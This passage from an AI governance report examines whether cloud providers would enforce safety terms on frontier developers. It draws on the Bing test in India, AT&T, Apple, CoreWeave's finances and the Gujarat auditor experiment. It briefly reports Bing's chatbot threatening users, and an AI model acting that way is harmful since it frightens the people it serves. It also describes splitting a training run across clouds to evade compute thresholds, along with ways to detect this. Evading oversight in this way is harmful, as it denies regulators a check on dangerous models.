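However, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model, and Microsoft offered it on Azure the same day. The lack of a system card didn't delay that release, and it may not be why Microsoft held back xAI's Grok 4, since the Hitler posts alone could have been the reason.

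Separating the effect of ownership from the effect of risk would require an OpenAI model that had failed as badly as Grok just before its release on Azure. The nearest example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. In February 2023 it threatened some users and declared love for a journalist. Microsoft kept the product running but initially limited conversations to five exchanges. That was milder than Grok 4's 82-day wait, but Bing's chatbot was already available to users while Grok 4 wasn't yet on Azure, and companies often find it easier to postpone a launch than to withdraw a product.

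The Grok case shows that a cloud can hold back a developer's model for further testing and still keep the developer as a supplier. It is weak evidence that the cloud was too strict with a rival, because the extra caution looks justified. It is evidence of leniency toward OpenAI only if GPT-5 needed testing that it didn't get.

### The Bing test in India

A stronger example of leniency comes from the same partnership three years earlier. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve the release of OpenAI's most capable models. In June 2024, Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Kokotajlo said that some OpenAI staff believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4, and that he had heard the board hadn't approved the test.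 By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new version more widely.

Microsoft at first denied that the Indian test had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, then corrected itself. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said that the Bing team had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. Microsoft accepted that the board hadn't reviewed these tests beforehand, but maintained that the wider release in early 2023 had gone through a review.

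The correction makes the central fact fairly secure, because Microsoft had every reason to keep denying Kokotajlo's second-hand claim. There is also public evidence from November 2022, when a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney, the name Bing's chatbot would use for itself the following February. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) says an OpenAI board member heard about the breach in passing from an employee, not from the company's managers.

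Microsoft thus tested an affiliated lab's model on the public without a safety review it had agreed to. It broke a joint rule with the lab to benefit its own search engine, whereas advocates of separation worry about a cloud provider excusing a lab from the provider's terms. The tests were small, and nobody has shown that they caused serious harm. Microsoft wasn't offering competitors' frontier models in 2022, so its treatment of OpenAI's model can't be compared with its treatment of a rival's. A company with no stake in OpenAI might also have skipped the review if it was in a hurry to launch a product.

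The case does show how such a breach becomes known. It took a complaint from a stranger, a former employee willing to talk and a newspaper, and the public heard about it some 18 months after the test.

### AT&T's protective device

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T ran the American long-distance network and most local telephone service, and its subsidiary Western Electric made the telephones. Its tariff, the terms of service it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), barred customers from attaching any equipment that the telephone company hadn't supplied. AT&T defended the ban on safety grounds, arguing that a faulty device could injure repair staff or spoil other people's calls.

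AT&T applied the ban even to harmless objects such as the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that other people in the room couldn't overhear. The FCC sided with AT&T, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in 1956, holding that subscribers could use their telephones in ways that helped them and didn't harm the public.

#### The Carterfone decision

Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold a device that connected two-way radios to the telephone network. It let someone at a ranch or an oil field, for example, talk to a person at home:

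1. An operator at a radio base station had the radio user on one line and the telephone caller on the other.
2. The operator placed the telephone's handset in a cradle on the Carterfone.
3. When the telephone caller spoke, a voice-operated switch turned on the radio transmitter.
4. When the caller stopped, the transmitter switched off and the caller could hear the radio user's reply.

Carter's device had no electrical connection to the telephone line. He sold about 3,500 between 1959 and 1966, while AT&T warned its customers that using one would break the tariff. Carter sued under antitrust law, and the court asked the FCC to rule on the tariff first.

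In June 1968 the FCC found that the Carterfone didn't harm the network and that AT&T's ban on outside devices had been unreasonable and discriminatory from the start. It accepted that AT&T could keep out devices that caused harm, but AT&T couldn't presume that every device made by others did. The FCC invited the telephone companies to propose reasonable standards.

#### From a ban to a box

AT&T's new tariff took effect in January 1969. Customers could now connect other companies' equipment, but only through a "protective connecting arrangement", a device that AT&T supplied, installed and maintained for a fee. AT&T's own equipment needed no such device, so a business that bought a competitor's switchboard had to pay AT&T extra and wait for the installation.

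In 1970 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences advised the FCC that uncontrolled connection to the telephone network could do real harm through dangerous voltages, signals that were too strong, poorly balanced lines that leaked noise into other calls, and faulty dialling signals. It said there were two acceptable ways to prevent this. One was the protective device, and the other was to set technical standards and certify equipment that met them.

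The FCC chose certification in 1975, after years of further inquiry. It concluded that AT&T's requirement discriminated unreasonably among users and among equipment suppliers. Under the new programme, a manufacturer tested its product against published limits for the four kinds of harm and sent the results to the FCC. The FCC then registered the product, and customers could plug it directly into a standard socket. In 1976 the agency extended the programme to office switchboards and other larger systems. AT&T's own new equipment had to meet the same limits.

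Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the programme in court, and it didn't take full effect until after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 1977. For nearly nine years, competitors had paid for a box that AT&T's own products didn't need. If a dispute over a safety term lasted that long, many generations of AI models would come and go before it was settled.

#### The Litton judgment

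Litton Systems competed with AT&T to sell office telephone systems in the early 1970s and then left the business. It sued AT&T, and in 1981 a jury in New York decided that AT&T had used the protective device to keep competitors out. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 1983. American antitrust law triples a successful plaintiff's damages, so Litton's award of about $92 million became roughly $277 million.

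AT&T argued that it couldn't be liable for following a tariff on file with the FCC. The court disagreed, because AT&T had designed the requirement itself and the FCC had only let it take effect. By this reasoning, a cloud provider with its own AI lab might not be able to excuse an unfair safety term on the grounds that a regulator knew about it and didn't intervene.

The judgment is strong evidence that AT&T was too strict with rivals. The FCC, a specialist agency, found the device requirement unnecessary once standards were available, and a jury that had heard both sides blamed AT&T for imposing it. The judgment is much weaker evidence that AT&T was too lenient with itself. AT&T exempted its own telephones from the requirement, but neither the FCC nor the court concluded that those telephones were damaging the network. If no telephone needed the device, AT&T was right to exempt its own.

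Certification replaced the protective device years before AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984. A common standard, an outside certifier and a duty on AT&T to meet the same limits solved this particular problem while AT&T still owned both the network and the factory. This was possible because the harms were physical quantities, such as voltage and signal strength, that an engineer could measure in the same way on anyone's equipment. Tests of whether an AI model is dangerous are far less settled.

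### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple controls which apps can run on an iPhone and also competes with some app developers for advertising. In April 2021 it introduced App Tracking Transparency (ATT), which requires apps to show a prompt, written largely by Apple, asking for permission before they track a user's activity across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the app can't read the phone's advertising identifier, a number that lets advertisers recognise the same device across apps.

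Platform privacy rules are similar in structure to safety terms, though privacy isn't safety in the sense used in this report. The platform's owner imposes a protective rule on everyone who depends on the platform, for a purpose most people support.

#### The French decision

Associations of advertisers and publishers complained to the French competition authority about Apple's App Tracking Transparency prompt. In March 2021 the authority declined to suspend the prompt before its launch but continued investigating. On 31 March 2025 it fined Apple €150 million for abusing its dominant position in the distribution of apps between April 2021 and July 2023.

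The authority objected to how Apple had implemented the prompt, not to the prompt's aim. It found the implementation neither necessary for protecting users' data nor proportionate to that aim.

French privacy law already required apps to get users' consent, and Apple's prompt didn't contain the information it required, so app makers had to show a second window of their own. The French data protection regulator, the CNIL, had advised that modest changes would let Apple's prompt serve both purposes, but Apple hadn't made them.

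The two windows also made it easier to refuse tracking than to allow it, because users had to refuse only once but agree twice. The authority thought this made the choice less neutral and cost app makers money, especially small ones that depended on advertising and had little data of their own.

Finally, Apple treated itself differently from other companies. At first it didn't ask users of its own apps for consent to personalised advertising. From its next major software release, in September 2021, it asked for their consent in a single window, while other companies still had to show two.

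The fine equaled about four hours of Apple's revenue at the time. Apple also had to publish a summary of the decision on its website. The authority didn't order any specific change to the prompt.

#### Decisions elsewhere

Other European authorities reached similar views. In a preliminary assessment in February 2025, Germany's Bundeskartellamt counted up to four consecutive consent windows for other companies' apps and no more than two for Apple's. It also criticised Apple's definition of tracking, which covers only data combined across companies, so Apple can combine data from its own App Store, user accounts and devices without meeting it. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority fined Apple about €98.6 million, mainly because it considered the double request for consent disproportionate. Poland's authority opened an investigation in November 2025.

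The German point about definitions matters for clouds. Apple could truthfully say that its rule applied to all developers, including itself, because it had written the rule to cover something it didn't need to do. A cloud provider with its own lab could likewise require an audit from every developer that "transfers model weights into" its data centres. Its lab would avoid the audit because it would have trained its models there from the start.

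#### Apple's defence

Apple says the prompt gives users clear control over their data, is the same for every developer, including Apple, and has had support from consumers, privacy campaigners and data protection authorities. Apple doesn't show the prompt in its own apps. It says this is because it doesn't track people across other companies' products. It also says it holds itself to a higher standard than other developers because it asks permission for personalised advertising even when it uses only its own data. In October 2025 it warned that pressure from regulators might force it to withdraw the feature in Europe.

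Part of this defence is sound. Tracking someone across thousands of unrelated apps arguably intrudes more than using data from one company's services, and a rule may treat different conduct differently. Many complainants also earned more when users didn't realise that anyone was tracking them, so their opposition doesn't prove that the prompt was unfair.

The defence is weaker on the double consent. Apple could have protected users equally well with one properly worded window, as the CNIL's advice indicated, and the second window burdened only its competitors. Apple's own advertising business also gained. The Financial Times reported in October 2021 that the business's share of iPhone app downloads that followed an ad click had risen from 17% to 58% in a year, according to the measurement company Branch. A rise like that would give a regulator good reason to look closely, but it could have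 happened even under a fair rule, because any limit on tracking favours companies with plenty of their own data.

### Which finding the evidence supports

Most of the firm evidence shows owners being too strict with rivals. AT&T's protective device is the best example, because an agency, a jury and an appeals court all found against the company. The French and Italian decisions on double consent are further examples. In each case the authorities accepted the owner's stated purpose as legitimate but found that the owner had burdened competitors more than that purpose required.

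There is much less evidence that owners are lenient toward their own businesses, and the clearest finding also involves Apple. In December 2022 the CNIL fined Apple €8 million because an earlier version of the iPhone's software used identifiers to personalise advertisements in the App Store without valid consent. The setting was on by default, and users had to go through several menus to turn it off. The finding rests on a legal minimum rather than a comparison with other companies. Apple fell below that minimum in its own store during the same months in which it was requiring others to get explicit permission.

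The Bing test is the only comparable case involving an AI lab, because there too the company failed to meet a fixed standard, in this case the board's approval. The SpaceX lease and the Grok 4 delay show differences in treatment, but not which side, if either, was treated wrongly. Google's special abuse monitoring for some of Anthropic's models is some evidence that it isn't lenient with Anthropic.

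Infrastructure owners' excess strictness toward rivals may outnumber their leniency toward themselves by less than the known cases suggest, because leniency usually goes unreported. Apple's leniency was unusually easy to find because its advertising settings were on every customer's phone. The CNIL acted on a complaint from a French association of start-ups, and its inspectors could check the facts on an ordinary iPhone. If Google's cloud excused DeepMind from a security audit, the evidence would be in internal messages and in the records of a data centre that no outsider can enter.

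## Can an unaffiliated cloud refuse its largest customer?

AT&T and Apple had millions of customers, so losing one would have made little difference to either company. A cloud that rents chips to frontier developers may have only a handful of large customers. A cloud that gets a third of its revenue from one customer has a strong reason to be lenient with that customer, whether or not the cloud owns a lab.

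### How much depends on one customer

CoreWeave is the best-documented example, because it has no stake in a frontier developer and American securities rules require it to disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue. The first two rows below come from CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter. The last row combines the third-quarter revenue that CoreWeave (2026) announced with a share from *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026).

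| Quarter | Total revenue | Largest customer's share | Revenue from that customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $982 million | 72% | about $707 million |
| January to March 2026 | $2,078 million | 45% | about $935 million |
| July to September 2026 | $3,661 million | 30% | about $1,098 million |

CoreWeave has become less dependent on its largest customer, although the amount at stake has grown by more than half. According to Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025), its backlog of future orders has also become less concentrated, with no customer accounting for more than 35% by November 2025, down from 85% at the start of that year. Nebius, another specialised cloud, gets 33% of its revenue from its largest customer, by Sean's count.

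CoreWeave identifies these customers only by letter, and "Customer A" may be a different company in different reports. But its 2025 prospectus named Microsoft as the source of 62% of its 2024 revenue. Microsoft is an integrated cloud and may rent chips to serve someone else. In that case, CoreWeave would need Microsoft's help to apply a safety term to the developer using the chips.

Microsoft gets only about a tenth of its revenue from OpenAI, so it could afford to lose OpenAI more easily than CoreWeave could afford to lose its largest customer. That advantage would shrink if Microsoft had to sell its cloud business, because the same payments from OpenAI would make up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue.

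Oracle's dependence is harder to measure because Oracle doesn't appear to have published OpenAI's share of its backlog, the contracted work it hasn't yet delivered. GuruFocus' *Oracle Secures $300B OpenAI Deal, Boosting Cloud Backlog* describes a five-year contract worth $300 billion. Oracle reported a backlog of $455 billion in September 2025, and AESOP Academy (2026) puts it at $638 billion in June 2026. If both totals included the whole contract, OpenAI's share fell from roughly 66% to 47%. GuruFocus attributes $317 billion of new backlog to the agreement, which is more than the contract's value, so it has probably counted other customers' orders as OpenAI's.

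Spread evenly over five years, the contract would bring Oracle $60 billion a year. Oracle's total revenue was $67.4 billion in the year to May 2026. Unlike CoreWeave, Oracle has a large software business to fall back on, but OpenAI could still come to provide almost as much revenue as all of Oracle's current customers combined.

### The debt behind the contracts

Clouds borrow heavily to buy chips before the rent comes in, and lenders rely on the customer's promise to pay. CoreWeave does much of this through delayed-draw term loans, which a company can borrow in stages as it buys equipment:

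1. CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary to own the equipment for certain sites.
2. The subsidiary borrows against the price of the equipment and its projected ability to repay.
3. Customers' payments cover the interest and, later, the principal.
4. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can claim its assets.

At the end of March 2026, these loans made up $11.8 billion of CoreWeave's $25.1 billion of debt. That month a subsidiary arranged another facility of up to $8.5 billion, of which it had so far drawn about $1.3 billion. Its lenders can claim almost everything the subsidiary owns but, with limited exceptions, not the parent's other assets. That protects the rest of CoreWeave if one project fails. But if CoreWeave suspended the customer and the subsidiary then missed its payments, the lenders could take the chips serving that customer.

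By November, CoreWeave's total debt had reached about $46.9 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). As of March, CoreWeave had also committed to $40.7 billion in future payments on leases for buildings it wasn't yet using. It would still have to pay its lenders and landlords even if it had a good safety reason for turning off a customer's machines.

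Oracle raised $18 billion in September 2025 and was in talks for another $38 billion, GuruFocus reported. In the year to May 2027, Oracle expects net capital spending of about $70 billion and expects to raise about $40 billion in new debt and equity. According to AESOP Academy, most of its backlog is large AI contracts in which customers pay for the chips in advance or supply their own. Oracle therefore has less of its own money at risk, but if it suspended a customer, it couldn't rent that customer's chips to someone else.

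### A month without the largest customer

CoreWeave's third-quarter figures give an idea of what a suspension would cost. The example below divides the quarter into three equal months and assumes that the largest customer provides 30% of revenue, pays nothing while suspended and that the chips it uses sit idle. It also assumes that costs stay the same, although in practice the cloud would save some electricity.

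| $ million per month | Normal | Largest customer suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,220 | 854 |
| Operating costs | 1,151 | 1,151 |
| Operating profit or loss | 69 | −297 |
| Net interest | 282 | 282 |
| Result after interest | −213 | −579 |

The suspension would cost about $366 million, more than the quarter's operating profit of $207 million. Interest costs are also rising. RTTNews' *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026) gives a forecast of $1.05 to $1.15 billion in interest for the fourth quarter, or roughly $367 million a month at the midpoint, which the largest customer's rent would just about cover.

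Much of the operating cost is depreciation, which doesn't use up cash in the month. CoreWeave's adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation were about $752 million a month. After interest, that leaves $470 million in a normal month and $104 million during the suspension, so CoreWeave could probably keep paying interest but would have trouble repaying principal. In March, it had $6.1 billion to repay over the remaining nine months of 2026, or about $674 million a month, which is more than it has left even in a normal month. It therefore depends on new loans and customers' deposits, and lenders might hesitate after seeing it suspend its largest customer.

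In the earlier enforcement model, an unaffiliated cloud acts only if the harm it expects to avoid is greater than the margin it gives up, which here is $366 million. If an accident would cost the cloud $10 billion, suspending the customer for a month would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of the accident by at least 3.7 percentage points. Limited liability also caps shareholders' losses. IBTimes Australia put CoreWeave's market value at about $31.6 billion, so even if an accident would wipe out the company, the suspension would have to lower the probability of the accident by about 1.2 points. A smaller reduction might be well worth it for the public but wouldn't make up for the margin shareholders lose.

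The contract could change this calculation. If it let the cloud suspend service over a safety breach and still charge the full fee, the suspension might cost the cloud nothing at first. Without such a clause, the customer might treat the suspension as an outage, claim credits or damages, and try to leave. Losing the customer would cost the cloud about $4.4 billion a year until it found a replacement.

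A cheaper option is for the cloud to maintain existing service but refuse the customer's next order. No machines would go idle, and the customer's payments would continue to back the cloud's existing loans. The refusal would matter to a developer that needed more chips every few months, but it would not stop a dangerous model already running on the chips the developer had.

### Financial ties that outlast separation

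Separating clouds from labs wouldn't necessarily affect companies that invest in both. Nvidia holds shares in CoreWeave and Nebius and has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. It bought 23 million CoreWeave shares for almost $2 billion in a private sale recorded in CoreWeave's first-quarter report. Nvidia also supplies most of CoreWeave's chips, so it can profit from the cloud, from the labs the cloud serves and from each new data centre. A safety term that delayed a lab's expansion could reduce Nvidia's profit from all three. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has pressed a cloud to relax safety terms, but a cloud would have reason to avoid upsetting an investor that also controls its supply of scarce chips.

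Nvidia's support could also make a cloud less dependent on its customers. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell, through April 2032, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion. CoreWeave would lose much less by suspending a customer if the deal covered the chips that were freed, but it might not, since those chips could still count as sold.

Customers can hold shares in their cloud too. In March 2025 CoreWeave issued 9 million shares, worth $350 million, to a "strategic customer" when the two signed a contract. The date and amount match its announced deal with OpenAI. Those shares would be less than 2% of the total a year later, far too few to control the company. But they are evidence of the customer's bargaining power, because CoreWeave recorded them in its accounts as a "contract incentive". A supplier that had to give a customer that much stock to win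 its business was in a poor position to demand an extra audit.

Long contracts also keep developers tied to a cloud. About 98% of CoreWeave's revenue comes from customers who have committed to capacity in advance, and at the end of March 2026 it still had $98.8 billion of this work to deliver. It expected to earn 36% of that within two years, 39% in the following two, and the rest by the end of the seventh year. Customers generally have to pay whether or not they use the capacity, so a developer that dislikes a safety term can't simply leave.

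The same contract can prevent the cloud from adding that term later. If it requires only lawful use and prompt payment, a cloud that later wants an evaluation report may have to wait years, until renewal, to require one. CoreWeave's future revenue also depends on delivering the service and keeping it available. A cloud that wanted the right to suspend service would need to include it in the contract at signing and specify who bears the cost.

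### What the compute shortage changes

By late 2026, CoreWeave was in a much better bargaining position than when it gave a customer shares. In August its chief executive described near-term capacity as "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). The company raised its prices by 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, or 37.5% altogether. In November it expected customers to pay about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months.

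In these conditions a suspended customer is easier to replace. Suppose the customer's contract was at the old price and the cloud could rent the same chips to others for 37.5% more. The cloud would break even on a 30-day suspension if the chips were idle for about eight days. If it had to replace the customer permanently and the chips were idle for a month, the higher rent would recover the $366 million in less than three months. This example favors the cloud, because a large cluster may need rewiring or new software before someone else can use it, and the cloud must first have a legal right to take it back.

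Developers have also accepted capacity from suppliers they had reason to distrust. Anthropic leased Colossus 1 from SpaceX, a direct competitor, because it was severely short of compute, according to Axios. Amodei said that the company had planned for tenfold annual growth but that revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter. OpenAI had earlier taken capacity originally intended for Musk, its opponent in court. Google also rents chips from SpaceX, despite running one of the world's largest clouds.

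These deals show that a developer short of chips will rent from an awkward provider. They don't show that it would accept a burdensome safety condition, since the published terms contain none. CoreWeave, too, appears to have used its leverage mainly to get higher prices and earlier payment, though it could probably have got some safety terms as well. An outside audit costing $10 million would add about 0.2% to the annual bill of a customer paying $366 million a month. The developer would object much more if the audit delayed its next model by several weeks.

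A supplier can lack leverage even during a market-wide shortage. SpaceX had spare chips in Colossus 1, and renting them out let it avoid a write-down of several billion dollars before its share sale, according to Axios. It therefore needed a tenant, which left it less able to insist on burdensome conditions than the shortage alone would suggest.

CoreWeave's leverage would weaken quickly if supply caught up with demand. If the price of compute fell to 25% below the customer's contract rate, a replacement customer would pay about $275 million a month instead of $366 million. Even if the chips were never idle, CoreWeave would lose about $92 million a month for the rest of the original contract, which might run five years, and its loan payments wouldn't fall. CoreWeave's shares fell about 42% in the month before its November results, partly because investors already feared that AI spending would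 slow.

A cloud that wants safety terms therefore has a reason to write them into contracts while chips are scarce. If in 2026 a developer gave the cloud a right to suspend service, that right would still apply in 2030, when the developer might easily find chips elsewhere. But the contract would not ensure that the cloud was still willing to use the right, because the cloud would lose the most from a suspension in a weak market.

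### Paid checkers in Gujarat

A cloud enforcing terms against its largest customer is judging a company that pays it. Accountants and credit-rating agencies often have the same problem, and the best experiment on it was run in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how factories obtained their environmental audits.

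Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had hired and paid private auditors, who visited three times a year and reported to the regulator. The regulator could strike off a dishonest auditor, and no auditor could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about $480 for an audit, while a proper one cost around $800 at a typical textile plant. The researchers concluded that auditors often reported measurements they hadn't taken.

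The two-year experiment began in 2009 and covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the existing system. The others got a new one with four features:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each factory's auditor, and the factory had to use that firm.
- **Central payment.** A common pool, which the researchers had funded, paid auditors a fixed fee of about $900, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
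- **Repeat checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Incentive pay.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

To check auditors' reports under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the factories still using it. Auditors there had reported that 7% of readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, were above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely passed about 29% of readings.

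The new system reduced false passes by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. But auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly in water pollution. The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. But the share of readings within the legal limits didn't rise significantly, and a few factories with extreme readings account for part of the estimated fall. Limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The evidence that factories reported more honestly is therefore stronger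 than the evidence that they polluted less.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four features as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when incentive pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. They also argue that the features support one another. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat checks.

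### What could carry over to compute

Nobody could assign clouds to developers at random. A developer needs a particular number of chips, of a type its software can use, in buildings with enough power, and it often reserves them years before they exist. Moving a training run to a randomly chosen cloud every year would be very wasteful. A central pool could pay for an audit, but it couldn't sensibly replace the $366 million a month that a cloud earns from renting out its chips.

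Both features would work better for the people who examine the developer. A cloud could require a report from an outside evaluator whom someone else had chosen and paid. The developer couldn't shop for a lenient evaluator, and the cloud would no longer have to judge its best customer. But random assignment requires a reasonable number of qualified evaluators. More than 30 auditing firms took part in the Gujarat experiment each year. If only three organisations could test a frontier model properly, a developer would soon know all of them and might offer jobs to their staff.

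Repeat checks would work well for some safety terms. A second engineer could recalculate a customer's compute use from meters and chip records, or inspect the locks at a data centre, and expect nearly the same result. Tests of a model for dangerous abilities are harder to repeat, because the result can depend on the evaluator's skill and the developer may have changed the model since the first test.

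A 20% sample would also be too small with so few frontier developers. If six developers each submitted four evaluations a year, an inspector would repeat about five of the 24, and any one developer would have a 41% chance of having none of its evaluations repeated that year. Repeating all 24 would be safer and probably cost little compared with the developers' compute bills.

Incentive pay is the hardest feature to copy. In Gujarat, the second measurement was a reasonable standard for judging the first, but if two evaluators disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the second isn't necessarily right. Paying evaluators to agree could discourage the more skilled one from reporting a danger that the other missed.

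The experiment also depended on a regulator that could enforce its decisions. In the year before it began, the regulator had the electricity or water cut off at least once at about one in ten of the factories. The power company, the closest equivalent to a cloud in this system, didn't have to inspect the factory or decide whether its pollution justified losing a customer. If someone outside the cloud made that decision for frontier developers, a cloud could cut off its largest customer without weighing the rent against the danger, but it would still need a way to survive losing the $366 million.

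## Would competing clouds keep the same terms?

When a cloud provider cuts off a customer over a safety breach, a competitor may take the customer on, which would contradict an assumption of the enforcement model. Anthropic already rents from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX at the same time. A developer that dislikes one provider's terms can look for easier ones elsewhere, and each provider knows that its competitors might offer them.

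### Competing on leniency

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two unaffiliated clouds, A and B, each serve two developers and earn a margin of 20 from each one. Both clouds require a costly safety term. If either cloud drops the term, one of the other's developers switches to that cloud. Each developer that skips the term exposes its cloud to an expected harm of 5.

| | B keeps the term | B drops the term |
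|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the term** | A earns 40, B earns 40 | A earns 20, B earns 45 |
| **A drops the term** | A earns 45, B earns 20 | A earns 30, B earns 30 |

If B keeps the term, A earns 45 by dropping it (60 from three customers minus 15 in expected harm), compared with 40 by keeping it. If B drops the term, A earns 10 more by dropping it too. B faces the same choice, so both clouds drop the term and earn 30 each, although each would have earned 40 if both had kept it. Neither cloud owns a lab, so structural separation wouldn't solve this problem.

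The clouds might still keep the term if they face the same choice every year. A would gain 5 in the first year by dropping it, then lose 10 in every later year once B had dropped it too. But the later losses deter A only if B would find out, and most contracts between clouds and large labs are secret. A single contract can also be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which makes one year's gain unusually tempting. The temptation is weaker during a shortage, because a cloud with no spare chips can't take on another cloud's customer.

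Three changes could make keeping the term the better choice. The next table shows what A would earn under each.

| Change | If B keeps the term | If B drops the term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 by keeping, 45 by dropping | 20 by keeping, 30 by dropping |
| A legal minimum, with an expected fine of 15 | 40 by keeping, 30 by dropping | 20 by keeping, 15 by dropping |
| Liability that raises expected harm from 5 to 12 per developer | 40 by keeping, 24 by dropping | 20 by keeping, 16 by dropping |
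| A standard that the developers' customers and insurers demand | 40 by keeping, 15 by dropping | 60 by keeping, 30 by dropping |

An expected fine of 15 could be a fine of 150 that regulators impose one time in ten. The expected fine has to exceed 10 to work reliably. At 8, each cloud would keep the term if the other did, but drop it if the other had already dropped it.

Under shared liability, a cloud pays part of the damage when a developer it hosts causes an accident. The cloud that hosted the developer has to make this payment itself. If the two clouds instead split all such costs equally, B would pay half of the 36 in harm that A's three customers caused. A would then earn 42 by dropping the term while B kept it, more than the 40 it would earn by keeping the term.

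In the last row, developers move toward the stricter cloud. A bank might refuse to buy a model, or an insurer might refuse to cover its developer, unless the developer's cloud requires an outside security audit. A would then lose a customer if it dropped the term. This works without a regulator, but only if buyers care about the term. A bank has good reason to demand protection for its own data, but much less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help a stranger make a weapon.

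So far there is little leniency to observe, because the large clouds' standard terms contain no costly safety condition for a competitor to drop.

### Splitting a run across clouds

A developer can also avoid a term without finding a lenient cloud. Suppose every cloud requires an outside evaluation of any model trained with at least 10^26 operations. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 could split it into three parts of 4 × 10^25 and give each part to a different cloud. Each cloud's compute accounting would then show only 40% of the threshold. This resembles structuring, in which bank customers break up a large payment to stay below a reporting limit.

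The developer could use all three clouds at once, or use them one after another, copying the unfinished model from each to the next. The table assumes H100 chips at 10^15 operations per second and 34% utilisation.

| How the developer splits the run | Chips at each cloud | Time at each cloud | Operations at each cloud | What those chips could do in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cloud after another | 38,000 | 36 days | 4 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
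| All three at once | about 12,700 | 108 days | 4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |

A cloud that tracks the rate of use would notice the 38,000 chips on the first day, because a customer with that many could reach the threshold in 90 days. It would miss the 12,700, which are too few to do so. Using three clouds at once is harder for the developer, since the chips have to keep exchanging results over long-distance links. Heim and colleagues note that clouds already meter data entering and leaving a cluster, which could reveal that machines elsewhere had joined the run. Moving from one cloud to the next leaves a smaller trace, because the developer needs to copy the model's weights only twice, and the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits each.

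To catch the simultaneous version, clouds would have to combine their records. An exchange could work like this:

1. Each cloud establishes who ultimately owns a customer and files its records under a common identifier for that owner.
2. Every month it sends the number of chips, the dates and the estimated operations to a body that all the clouds trust.
3. That body adds up the figures for each owner and alerts the clouds when the total or the combined rate passes the threshold.
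4. The clouds ask the developer what it is training and compare the answer with their own measurements.

The last step is necessary because a developer with three unrelated models of 4 × 10^25 operations would produce the same totals. The exchange would also fail if the developer had rented through three shell companies that nobody had connected. Heim and colleagues warn that details of training runs are commercially sensitive and that sharing them among competitors could raise antitrust problems, so they suggest a technical system that protects the underlying data. Reports would have to be more frequent than the twice-yearly results of the audits that Avellar and Grunewald propose, because a 108-day run could start and finish between two of them.

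Few companies would need to adopt the same terms. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Heim and colleagues also argue that a well-placed threshold discourages splitting. Each new generation of models has needed about ten times as much training compute as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would have to spread the next generation over more than ten clouds, and there may not be ten with enough chips. The argument is weaker for a developer that wants to exceed the threshold only slightly, like the one in the example, and it depends on someone raising the threshold as models grow.

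A threshold of 10^26 operations is now low for the largest labs. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, its whole fleet could have performed that many in about two days. OpenAI could hardly pass as a small customer by splitting its work across clouds, though splitting is more useful to a little-known developer.

### Moving to another country

A cloud provider can apply its own contract terms in every country where it has machines. If Amazon required an evaluation report from all its customers, a developer couldn't avoid the requirement by moving a job from Amazon's data centres in Virginia to those in Singapore, and would have to switch to another cloud. Developers can more easily avoid terms that rest on national law by moving their work abroad, because a legal minimum in one country doesn't bind a cloud that operates only in another.

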